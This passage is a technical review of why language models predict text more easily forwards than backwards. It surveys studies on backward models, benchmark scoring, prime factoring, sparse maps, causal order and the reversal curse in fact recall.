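The scoring rule can matter more than the model's direction. Depending on the rule, the same backward model scores from 25% to 44% on OpenBookQA. With the undivided total, it scores below the forward model on all eleven benchmarks, including the four where it scored higher before. On PIQA, changing the rule shrinks its deficit from 17 percentage points to 4. Averaged over the eleven benchmarks, the backward model scores 41.8% with its best rule, and the forward model scores 45.3%.

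The HellaSwag results also suggest that the scoring method affects the size of the backward deficit. The deficit is 22 points in Apple's largest models but only 5 in LEDOM's, although the models are of similar size and both teams' backward models had higher loss than their forward ones. Differences in training text might contribute, but the teams also scored the answer options differently. A backward model's result on a multiple-choice test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the options were scored.

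### Equal accuracy on neuroscience abstracts

A fairer comparison measures the probability that both models assign to the same complete text. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, did this with BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each pair contains the published abstract and a version in which neuroscientists changed the result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, while keeping the text coherent. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, so the model does not have to generate anything or place an answer before a question.

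The team used the same three sizes of GPT-2 and the same neuroscience papers as in its 2025 replication, but for the backward models it reversed the text letter by letter and trained a new tokenizer on the reversed text. The backward models were slightly more accurate than the forward ones, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.24). In both directions, the largest models did better than human experts.

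The claim in the paper's subtitle that the two directions perform "equivalently" applies only to accuracy. The backward models had higher perplexity at every size, but this difference is difficult to interpret because perplexity depends on the tokenizer, and the two tokenizers shared only 66% of their vocabulary.

In the 2025 replication, which used one tokenizer for both directions, Luo and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy on BrainBench (p = 0.19).

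One of the 2024 results disappeared in the corrected experiment. In the earlier experiment, the difficulty of abstracts for human experts correlated slightly more with their difficulty for forward models (0.13) than for backward models (0.05). After the correction, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.10, a difference well within chance. Luo and colleagues attribute the earlier difference to their own faulty setup.

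A forward and a backward model can be equally accurate on BrainBench even if their losses differ, because the test only compares a model's loss on two versions of the same abstract. Suppose a forward model has an average loss of 2.50 nats on the real abstract and 2.52 on the altered one. If a backward model's loss is 0.05 higher on both, its losses are 2.55 and 2.57, and it also picks the real abstract. The extra loss could change the choice only if it were larger for one version than for the other.

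BrainBench also has only 200 questions, so a true difference of two or three percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. At least for this task and these model sizes, the results rule out a large difference in accuracy between forward and backward models, but not a small one.

Luo and colleagues found that the models were also similar internally. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight the other tokens in their context, and both the forward and backward models gave high weights to the nearest and most distant tokens. Their internal representations of a text were also more similar to each other than to those of a model trained on shuffled tokens, although this similarity weakened in the deeper layers.

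### Texts that are easier backwards

BrainBench is evidence that forward and backward models reach equal accuracy. The main evidence that they reach equal loss comes from *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*. The paper used the architecture of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and trained on web text in English, German, Korean and Arabic. It reversed whole paragraphs or documents token by token.

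When the team started from the already trained Llama 2, the loss on reversed text fell quickly but stayed above the forward loss. A higher learning rate and a second pass through the data hardly changed this. The gap is not surprising, since Llama 2 had already learned from an enormous amount of forward text. When the team started from random weights, the two loss curves were almost identical in all four languages. They got the same result in English with a smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters.

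There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation of the arrow of time. The team gives loss curves without final values, which could hide a gap of one or two per cent. The paper is also unclear about what the curves compare. One passage describes separate training on forward and reversed text, while another attributes the equal losses to the model learning from both at once. If a single network learned both orders, the result shows that one model can handle both, but not that a backward model matches an otherwise identical forward one.

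The team then compared forward and backward losses on individual texts from seven sources. The differences clustered around zero, and more than half of the texts had lower loss in reverse. Books and scientific papers favoured the backward direction more than web pages did. For example, a gardening article about ladybugs had lower loss in reverse, while a software manual page that repeated the same line had lower loss forward.

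These differences would disappear in perfect models, but they are not just noise. The researchers ranked the texts by forward loss minus backward loss and selected a billion tokens from each end of the ranking. When they repeated this with the smaller architecture, over 90% of the selected texts were the same.

*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* also describes a practical use for the ranking. Llama 2 scored 45.3% on MMLU before this further training. Training it on the billion tokens that most favoured reverse raised the score to 46.2%, while a random billion lowered it to 43.6% and the billion that most favoured forward lowered it to 41.4%. GPT-4 rated the quality of sampled reverse-favouring texts at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for forward-favouring ones. Many of the forward-favouring examples are repetitive advertisements or lists of product features, so the ranking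 may work mainly as a filter for bad web pages.

### Where the results still conflict

Studies disagree on the share of texts that favour each direction. In the neuroscience experiment by Luo and colleagues, the largest forward model did better on roughly three-quarters of the texts, whereas in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* more than half favoured reverse. These results are hard to reconcile, although the second is compatible with a forward advantage on average, since a minority of texts could favour forward strongly enough to outweigh the rest. The studies used different corpora and tokenizers, their models differ almost tenfold in size, and the second may have trained one network in both directions. An experiment that changed these one at a time could find the cause.

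Experiments on reversed sentences disagree even more. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained a small GPT-2 on BabyLM. Reversing the sentences raised its perplexity from 21.00 to 21.24, or 0.011 nats per token. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* also reversed BabyLM's sentences and used a small GPT-2, but found a difference of 0.73 nats, more than sixty times as large. The same study found almost no difference with LSTMs, although LSTMs had a forward advantage in the original experiments.

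The Llama models had slightly lower perplexity on reversed sentences than on normal ones, at 4.34 versus 4.36 with 1 billion parameters and 4.18 versus 4.20 with 3 billion. This is surprising because the models had already trained on normal text, and it is the opposite of what happened when the Llama 2 team continued training on reversed documents. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* also reports mixed results, with only Italian, of its four languages, harder in normal order than in reverse.

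These sentence experiments are weak evidence about backward models because they keep the sentences in order and some of the models had already learned to predict forwards. The differences between them are also too large for word order alone to explain, so training time, special tokens or other details of the setup probably matter more. In the studies that trained separate models on fully reversed sequences with a shared tokenizer and reported losses or perplexities, the forward models did better on average at all but the smallest sizes.

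## Why would text be harder to predict backwards?

A perfect forward model and a perfect backward model would have the same loss, so the gap must come from something that real models fail to learn. Several theories explain why a model would learn one direction better than the other, but not why forwards is the easier direction in human languages.

Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two reasons a backward model could predict less accurately than a forward one. There may be no setting of its weights that computes the correct probabilities, or suitable weights may exist but training does not find them, in which case longer training might close the gap. They do not know which reason applies to natural language.

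### Multiplying and factoring primes

Computational difficulty alone can make text harder to predict backwards. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but mathematicians believe that recovering the primes from their product is very hard, and much of cryptography depends on this. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium in both directions on expressions consisting of two primes below 100,000, with the smaller first, followed by their product.

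The product was written with its units digit first so that the forward model could start where long multiplication starts. The multiplication sign was spread over three tokens and the sign before the product over seven, which gave the model extra positions in which to compute.

There are 9,592 primes below 100,000 and so about 46 million possible pairs. The lowest possible loss per expression is the logarithm of that number, 17.64 nats, in either direction. A perfect forward model would have all of this loss on the two primes, while a perfect backward model would have it all on the product.

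| | p | q | Product | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.20 |
| Backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 29.99 |

(Papadopoulos and colleagues give the backward total as 30.2, but their figures for the three parts add up to 29.99.)

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible. Its loss on the multiplication was 4.55 nats, compared with 23.03 for guessing ten random digits, so it had learned to multiply, though imperfectly.

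The backward model's loss on the product was 3.92 nats higher than necessary, because it had barely learned which ten-digit numbers are products of two primes. Its loss there was only 1.47 nats better than that of random digits, and learning that these products nearly always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 could account for 0.92 nats of that improvement.

The model's loss on q was then 8.41 nats. Without the product, the uncertainty about q is 8.98 nats, so the model gained only 0.57 nats of information from the product, even though the product determines q completely. Once it had both the product and q, it predicted p almost perfectly, since this only takes a division.

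Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that language models of reasonable size probably cannot represent the backward task, because a model that could would be an efficient factoring algorithm. This may be right for very large primes, but not for the five-digit primes in the experiment. A short program can factor any of their products in a fraction of a second with at most 9,592 divisions. A lookup table would also work, and the dataset's 100 million random pairs must have included most of the 46 million possible pairs. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a transformer learns to do with a fixed amount of computation per token, not about cryptographic hardness.

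Zhang and colleagues found that the order in which a multiplication is written decides which direction is easier to predict. They trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on nearly all 100 million multiplications of two four-digit numbers. When the factors came first (m × n = p), the forward model's loss was 0.86 nats per token and the backward model's was 0.94. When the product came first (p = m × n), the two losses swapped exactly. So transformers do better when the inputs of a calculation come before its result, and they have no general difficulty with reading from the end.

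Zhang and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice tests, but the results are harder to interpret. When the factors came first, the backward model chose the right product only 61% of the time, even when the score depended on a single missing factor. When the product came first, the forward model had to do a similar division and scored 99.9%. The researchers suggest that the wrong options were harder to tell apart when the factors came first.

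### Random strings

*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) tests for a gap between the two directions using data that requires no arithmetic. Sahasrabudhe generated 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings and trained a small GPT-2 to produce the second string from the first, or the first from the second. In one version, every input had its own target. In others, five or eight inputs shared a target, so the inverse task had several right answers. He then subtracted the lowest possible loss from the model's loss. That minimum is zero for the forward task and ln 5 or ln 8 for the inverse task with shared targets.

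With one input per target, the remaining loss was 3.60 nats in both directions. With five inputs, it was 0.91 nats forwards and 2.07 in the inverse direction, a gap of 1.16. The gap was only 0.22 nats in a simpler network that does not process tokens in sequence, and Sahasrabudhe concluded that the transformer architecture itself makes inversion harder.

The two tasks need different amounts of memory, so this result doesn't necessarily explain the arrow of time. With five inputs per target, the forward task requires storing 8,000 random targets and which target belongs to each input. The inverse task requires storing all 40,000 random inputs, which is about twice as much information. The experiment counts only the loss on the string the model must produce. If it compared whole texts, the forward model would also have to predict the 40,000 inputs, and the difference in memory would disappear.

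The comparison between architectures is also weak. The simpler network trained for 50 passes and GPT-2 for 20, at a tenth of the learning rate. When Sahasrabudhe started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, the gap shrank to 0.06 nats at five inputs per target, and at eight the inverse direction did better.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

In Shannon's theory, two variables always carry the same amount of information about each other. The product and the primes determine each other (the dataset fixes the order of the primes), so each carries 17.64 nats about the other. A real predictor can use much more of this information in one direction than in the other.

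Papadopoulos and colleagues point to V-information, a framework Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, as a way to measure this. V is a set of predictors, such as all networks of a certain size. The V-information from X to Y is how much access to X reduces the lowest loss that any predictor in the set can achieve on Y. If the set contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information and is the same in both directions, but if the set is restricted, the two directions can differ.

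The prime experiment gives rough estimates. Knowing the primes reduced the loss on the product from 21.56 to 4.55 nats, so they carried 17.01 nats of usable information about it. Knowing the product reduced the loss on the primes from 17.65 to 8.43 nats, so it carried only 9.22. The difference is 7.79 nats, which is exactly the gap between the two models' total losses. This is no coincidence. If a text consists of two parts, X followed by Y, then

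backward loss − forward loss = V-information from X to Y − V-information from Y to X

V-information therefore describes the gap precisely, but it does not explain why one direction has more usable information. It rearranges the same four losses.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that such a gap can exist even for the best possible fast predictor. They consider a one-way permutation, a function that rearranges the strings of n bits and is quick to compute, but that no fast program can undo except with negligible probability. Let X be a random string and Y the result of applying the function to it. Write H_T for the loss of the best model that runs in a limited time, where the best model is the one that minimises its own length plus its loss. Then

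H_T(X) + H_T(Y | X) < H_T(Y) + H_T(X | Y)

The difference grows faster than the logarithm of n. With unlimited time the two sides would be equal, by the chain rule. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Finzi and colleagues then tested a function that is less extreme than those used in cryptography. Rule 30 updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s based on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. After eight updates, each cell depends on at most 17 of the original cells, yet researchers believe the process is hard to reverse. A transformer that predicted the final row from the original row reached the lowest possible loss, but one that predicted the original row from the final row did not, and a gap remained as the rows became longer.

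They found a similar effect in chess games. One dataset listed each game's moves before its final position, and the other listed the position first. The position follows from the moves by simple rules, but recovering the moves from the position takes much more inference. The loss was higher when the position came first. The difference vanished at small computing budgets, where a model probably learns only surface patterns that both orders share. Similarly, small models show little or no arrow of time in experiments on natural language.

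The chess models also learned more in the harder order, according to the researchers' estimate of how much structure each model had stored in its weights. So a model with a higher loss has not necessarily learned less about the data.

These results answer the first question in principle, because one order can be harder to predict than another when computation is limited. They do not show that ordinary prose contains anything like rule 30. Both experiments also swap whole blocks and keep the order within each block, which is simpler than reversing a text token by token.

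### Sparse maps and their inverses

Language probably does not require factoring large numbers, so Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a less extreme cause by studying linear maps on bits. Such a map turns input bits x into output bits y, and each output bit is the sum of certain input bits, modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). A matrix of zeros and ones records which input bits each output bit depends on. The map is sparse if the matrix contains few ones.

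For example, let the first output bit equal the first input bit, and let every later output bit be

yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁ (mod 2)

The input 1011 becomes 1110. With 25 bits, the matrix has 49 ones, one for the first output bit and two for each of the other 24. To undo the map, we have to add up all the output bits so far:

xᵢ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ (mod 2)

This takes one output bit for x₁, two for x₂ and so on up to 25 for x₂₅, so the inverse matrix has 325 ones. Both maps preserve all the information, but the inverse combines many more bits.

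The example exaggerates the difficulty for a language model, which produces one bit at a time and can reuse the bits it has already produced. A backward model reads y and then predicts x from its last bit to its first. The last bit, x₂₅, depends on all 25 bits of y. After that, x₂₄ is x₂₅ + y₂₅, and each remaining bit can also be computed from two known bits. So only one of the 25 predictions is hard, and failing at it would add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total loss.

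Random sparse matrices also tend to have denser inverses. Papadopoulos and colleagues generated invertible 30 × 30 matrices with between 30 and 250 ones and found that the inverses had more ones on average, levelling off at about 450, half of all the entries. A matrix that only reorders the bits is one exception, since its inverse is just as sparse.

To test whether sparse maps are easier to learn, the team trained transformers with 162 million parameters on pairs of 25-bit strings related by matrices with 25 to 75 ones. Sparser matrices tended to give a lower final loss. Results varied a lot among the sparsest matrices, because a model either learned the whole map quickly or got stuck on the matrix's last few ones.

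A small change to a sparse map can also require a large change to its inverse. Suppose the 13th output bit in the example no longer depends on the 12th input bit. This changes one entry of the matrix but 156 entries of the inverse, because x₁₃ and every later input bit no longer depend on the first 12 output bits.

The team tested this with a 20-bit map whose matrix had 26 ones and whose inverse had 30. The forward model learned it quickly, while the backward model was stuck on a single bit for a long time. After both had learned the map almost perfectly, they flipped a few random entries of the forward matrix and trained each model for another 400 steps.

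| Entries flipped | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.354 ± 0.007 | 0.371 ± 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.367 ± 0.014 | 0.387 ± 0.013 |

The forward model adapted better in all three cases, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Even for four flips, where the difference is largest relative to the combined error of the two losses, it is only about 1.3 times that error.

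A transformer could represent any of these linear maps and their inverses, so the backward model's difficulty here is in learning them. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a stronger effect for circuits that also contain AND and OR gates, because the inverses of those circuits can be hard to compute as well as to learn.

Sparsity alone does not favour the forward direction. If the backward map were the sparse one, its inverse would usually be denser, and the backward model would have the advantage. The theory must also explain why language is sparse in the forward direction.

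### Did languages evolve to be learned forwards?

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that the reason is communication. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who share a language and predict it forwards. Carol, an alien, knows the same language but predicts it backwards. Alice wants to teach Bob a new version of the language by giving him examples.

Bob can learn the new version of the language only if it differs from the old one by a sparse change in the forward direction, and Alice must have been able to learn it too. The corresponding backward change is usually less sparse, so Carol, who learns backwards, will find the new version harder to learn than Bob does. Over many such changes, people can pass on only the versions that suit forward learners. If some relation were simpler in reverse, speakers would benefit from saying the second part first.

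This answers the second question, because the direction comes from the listener, who hears words in the order the speaker says them. It would also explain why the gap has the same sign in every language the team tested.

However, there is very little evidence for this argument. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not measure change in a real language or simulate a language passing between generations of learners. The perturbation experiment gives weak support to only one step, that a forward learner adapts more easily to a change that is sparse forwards. A better test would be to let artificial agents develop a language together. If the argument is right, agents that all predict backwards should develop a language with the opposite arrow of time.

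The theory also has to fit the evidence on where the gap arises. Speakers pass on a language's vocabulary and grammar, but La Rosa found almost no gap in sequences of parts of speech, and the gap in normal text grows as models use more context. If selection caused the gap, it must have acted on how people arrange a story or an argument over hundreds of words. This is possible, but the story of Alice and Bob gives no particular reason to expect it.

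A recent experiment confirms that the forward order is special without explaining why. *OrderGPT* (2026) describes a model with about 125 million parameters that learned its own order for generating web text, with no instruction to prefer the normal one. The order it settled on was almost exactly left to right, with a Kendall's tau of 0.997. (This measure is 1 for two identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.)

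### Causes before effects

Perhaps text is easier to predict forwards because it describes causes before their effects. Papadopoulos and colleagues relate this idea to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of the earlier variables and some independent noise:

Xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(X₁, …, Xᵢ, Zᵢ)

Here Zᵢ is the noise. Any set of variables can be written in this form, in any order, so the form alone does not single out a direction. But the functions may be simple in one order and complicated in another.

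The dataset of 81 multiplications from the first section is a small example. The two factors are independent and every digit is equally likely, so a forward model needs only one simple distribution and the rules of multiplication. A backward model has to learn how often each final digit occurs, which digits can precede it, and which factors remain possible. Both directions give each multiplication the same probability, but the backward one takes more learning.

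Texts do not always present causes before effects, though. Finzi and colleagues discuss the murder mystery, in which the author may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. A forward model has to infer the murderer from the clues, which the author never had to do. A backward model reads the murderer's name first and can use it to predict the clues. A news report that gives the outcome before the background may also suit a backward model. If causal order explains the arrow of time, the gap should vary with the kind of text and be largest for stories and instructions told in sequence.

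Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, tested a related idea with a measure from physics. He used GPT-2 to score passages with their sentences in the original order and in reverse. Reversing the sentences tended to lower the log-probability more for passages that describe a causal sequence than for passages whose sentences could come in any order. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave similar results.

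In *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, Taguchi (2026) analysed the same passages and found that causal order explains only a small part of the effect. Each passage had four sentences, which can appear in 24 orders. He calculated how much each order's score differed from that of its reversal, then ranked the original order among all 24 by this difference. The original order ranked high even in the non-causal passages. Across five models, causality accounted for 8% to 15% of the distance between the original order's rank and the rank expected by chance. The rest came from the sentences being in the order in which they were written.

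These passages give limited evidence about human writing because language models wrote them all, one token at a time. The label "causal" also reflects only the prompt's instructions. Neither Sagawa nor Taguchi trained a backward model. They measured how badly a forward model predicts reversed text, which is a different quantity from the arrow of time.

### Directional but equally predictable

The difference between these two quantities is easy to see in a process with three states, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. At each step, the process moves forward (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1. A typical sequence repeats ABC, with an occasional step back. Given a long recording, anyone could tell whether it was playing forwards or in reverse.

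Yet the process is equally predictable in both directions. Forwards, the uncertainty about the next state is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

In the backward direction, the previous state is one step behind with probability 0.9 and one step ahead with probability 0.1, so the uncertainty is again 0.325 nats. The two directions are also equally easy to learn, because a model needs the same small table of probabilities with two states swapped.

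Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, uses a measure of this kind of directionality called time-reversal divergence. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step between the distribution of sequences and the distribution of the same sequences reversed. It is zero if nobody could tell the two apart. For the three-state cycle it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats per step

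A perfect forward model would also have this much extra loss on reversed sequences if it weren't retrained. Its loss would rise from 0.325 to 2.08 nats, while a backward model trained on those sequences would have a loss of 0.325. A process can therefore be strongly directional and still have no arrow of time in the sense of a gap in loss between forward and backward models.

When Taguchi had GPT-2 score real passages with their tokens reversed, the median loss rose by 2.8 to 3.5 nats per token in each of five sets. In the original experiment, the gap between English models trained separately on forward and reversed text was only 0.022 nats. The increase in Taguchi's test is large mostly because a forward model has had almost no training on reversed word order. Training on reversed text removes nearly all of the increase, and only the small remainder needs a theory of learning or computation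 to explain it.

Sahasrabudhe goes further and argues that the training objective does not depend on direction, so forward and backward models should have indistinguishable learning curves. He presents this as a theorem and reports no experiments. Controlled experiments contradict the prediction, and the proof does not support it. The proof reverses both the text and the rule that determines which tokens the network can use, so the network still predicts each token from the same tokens as before and its loss stays the same. A real backward model predicts each token from the tokens that follow it. That is a different function to learn, so the learning curves can differ even though the lowest possible loss is the same in both directions.

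### Is the left context more informative?

Yin and colleagues attribute the higher loss of their backward models to coherence, causality and syntax. They say these make the text before a token more informative about it, on average, than the text after it. As the first section explained, the chain rule makes this impossible for the true distribution of text.

The claim could still be true of a limited model, because a network of a given size may be able to extract more information about a token from the text before it than from the text after it. But then the claim only restates that the backward model has a higher loss and does not explain why.

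Zhang and colleagues suggest, more carefully, that a direction is harder to learn when each step has more possible continuations. For a question and its answer, the number of possibilities can differ between the two directions, which may affect which model does better on a particular test. Over a whole text, however, the chain rule again makes the average uncertainty equal in both directions. The suggestion can therefore explain the arrow of time only if how well models learn depends on where the uncertainty falls as well as on its total, a question they leave for future work.

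The three causes Yin and colleagues name are worth testing separately. La Rosa's results count against syntax, at least for the order of parts of speech. Researchers could test coherence by shuffling the sentences within each document and training forward and backward models on the result. Shuffling would keep the syntax within each sentence but destroy the order of events and arguments. If the gap between the models disappeared, it would have to come from how sentences follow one another.

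## What is the reversal curse, and what causes it?

Word order also affects which facts a model can recall, and this effect is far larger than the small gap in loss between forward and backward models. Suppose a forward model learns from its training text that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* (both invented). The model answers correctly when asked who Daphne Barrington is, but gives the wrong name when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

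A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name. For example, a model that has learned "The capital of France is Paris" may be unable to name the country whose capital is Paris. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) notes that "A is B" is shorthand for any fact that links two things, and "B is A" for any valid question that starts from the second.

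### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, and paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on short documents that each stated one fact. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such facts can be stated in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used.

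The team used new wordings to test the models on the facts presented in only one order. The table shows how often the largest model (175 billion parameters) gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

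A model could have learned something about the reverse order without getting any answers right. To check this, the team gave the models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, and in eleven the random name was slightly more probable.

Changing the training settings, using a Llama model, or enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure a few days later in models trained from scratch, so the curse is not limited to fine-tuning. Their data consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people, according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024).

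Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real facts. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

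This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. Berglund's team did not know how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each pair in each order. The 33% also covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming the parent in those pairs is 100% by construction. Most of the parents are also much less famous than their children, and an obscure name may be a poor cue in any order. Llama-1 models without any chat training showed the same pattern, which suggests that GPT-4 was not just avoiding questions about private individuals.

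Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 the statement and three worked examples in the prompt, all four model sizes reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time. The curse therefore affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights, and does not come from an inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

### Newer models

On real facts, newer models show a much smaller gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions ask for whichever of two items the article mentions second, and reverse questions ask for the other. To exclude facts a model never learned, they compared the two question types only on facts the model could reproduce when it saw the original passage up to the missing item.

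GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

These results do not show that newer models have learned to reverse facts. The web states many facts in both orders, so a model may have learned the answer to a "reverse" question directly. In recent experiments where the training text gives each test fact in only one order, the curse is as strong as ever. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports near-zero accuracy for Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, after ordinary next-token training. That model is small, and none of these studies ran such a test on a model as large as GPT-5.

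Calderon and colleagues found that the disadvantage on reverse questions disappears in multiple-choice tests. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that models link the two items in both directions and only have trouble recalling the answer.

The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. The options for "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" include Daphne Barrington's name, so a model that can only get from the name to the film could recall what each person listed directed and choose the one that fits. The test therefore shows that the fact is in the model, but not that the model stores a link from the film to the director. Reasoning before answering might help in the same way, by producing candidate names to check, although Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps the model retrieve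 the fact.

### What the training loss leaves out

The simplest explanation of the curse is based on the loss. Training a forward model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" makes the description more probable after the name, because the model has to predict the description after reading the name.

The model predicts the name at the start of the document, before the film's title appears, so the loss on this sentence never involves the probability of the name given the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about the film to the model's representation of Daphne Barrington. Adding information about her to the representation of the film would also be sensible, but it would not reduce the loss on this sentence.

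*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof of this explanation. In the simplest case, the model is a square table of weights with a row and a column for every token. The weight in row A and column B is the score for B as the next token after A. Training on A followed by B raises this score but doesn't change the score for A after B, which is in row B and column A.

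They then proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. As training continues, the probability of the right answer in the trained order approaches 1. In the untrained order it never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the training data contains other facts in both orders, from which the model might have learned the general rule.

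They found the same thing in a transformer with 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 800 tokens. They trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but when tested on the 60 pairs in the order it hadn't seen, it did no better than chance.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested more directly whether a model has to be trained to predict A. They hid parts of each fact and trained models to fill them in. Models trained this way can answer some or nearly all reversed questions. When the researchers never hid A during training, accuracy on reversed questions dropped to zero on all three datasets they tried, including one where it had been 100%.

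### Ma's theorem about one-layer models

In a real transformer, the relevant table of scores is the product of two matrices, so its entries are not independent and an update for one fact can also change the scores for others. Training on "A is B" might therefore teach the model something about "B is A". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that this does not happen in a simplified one-layer model.

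The model could, for example, learn who is married to whom. Each input is a name and a relation. For "Alice" and "husband", the correct output is "Bob". Its attention is fixed so that the name and the relation count equally. The model learns a matrix W with a column for each name, a column for each relation, and a row for each possible answer. It scores an answer by averaging the numbers in that answer's row from the name's column and the relation's column.

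The training facts depend on the block of W that has the wives as inputs and the husbands as answers. To answer "Who is Bob's wife?", the model would need useful weights in a different block, with the husbands as inputs and the wives as answers.

The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Many different matrices would give the right answers to the training questions. With enough training, a model of this kind tends towards the one that separates right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin and has the smallest nuclear norm. (The margin is the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The nuclear norm is a measure of a matrix's size, the sum of its singular values.)

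No training question has a husband's name as input, so the weights in the husbands' columns don't affect the training margins. Non-zero weights there would increase the norm, so the smallest-norm solution sets them to zero. For a question about Bob's wife, Bob's column contributes nothing and the relation's column gives every wife the same score, so Alice's margin over every other wife is zero. With ten couples, the model can do no better than pick one of the ten wives at random.

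The theorem assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband", so the model starts with some information about inverse relations. The model still fails because this information doesn't help when the weights contain no association leading from Bob to his spouse.

The theorem's assumptions are far from how real language models work. Each name is a single token with its own vector, the attention never changes, and the result describes the outcome of very long training. But experiments matched the predictions. A one-layer model trained on ten pairs learned the predicted weights. Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on 100 randomly matched couples, learned the training facts but scored about zero on the reversed questions.

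The theorem applies to a particular training set, so it does not imply that forward models can never reverse facts. Ma and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy to about 50% by adding sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which do not state the reversed fact.

### Order or meaning?

If a model trained on "A is the father of B" cannot name A when asked about B, it may also be because the model does not understand how "father" relates to "son". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this from the effect of order.

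They generated small knowledge graphs, networks of facts about people and how they are related, and turned them into short paragraphs. For most of the graphs, the paragraphs included family relations in both directions, so a model could learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. For the test graphs, they included "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A". They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the paragraphs, and then on questions and answers about only the graphs with relations in both directions.

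The fact "A is the father of B" allows two revealing questions:

- "Who is the son of A?" The model has to infer this answer from the inverse relation, but A still comes before B, as in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" The text states this answer outright, but the model has to go from B to A.

Accuracy on questions like the one about the son reached over 95%, while accuracy on questions like the one about the father peaked at about 50%. If the models lacked an understanding of inverse relations, the question about the son should have been harder. The 50% is well above the near-zero results of other studies. This may be because the sentences in each paragraph came in random order, so A's name could sometimes have appeared after B's in another sentence.

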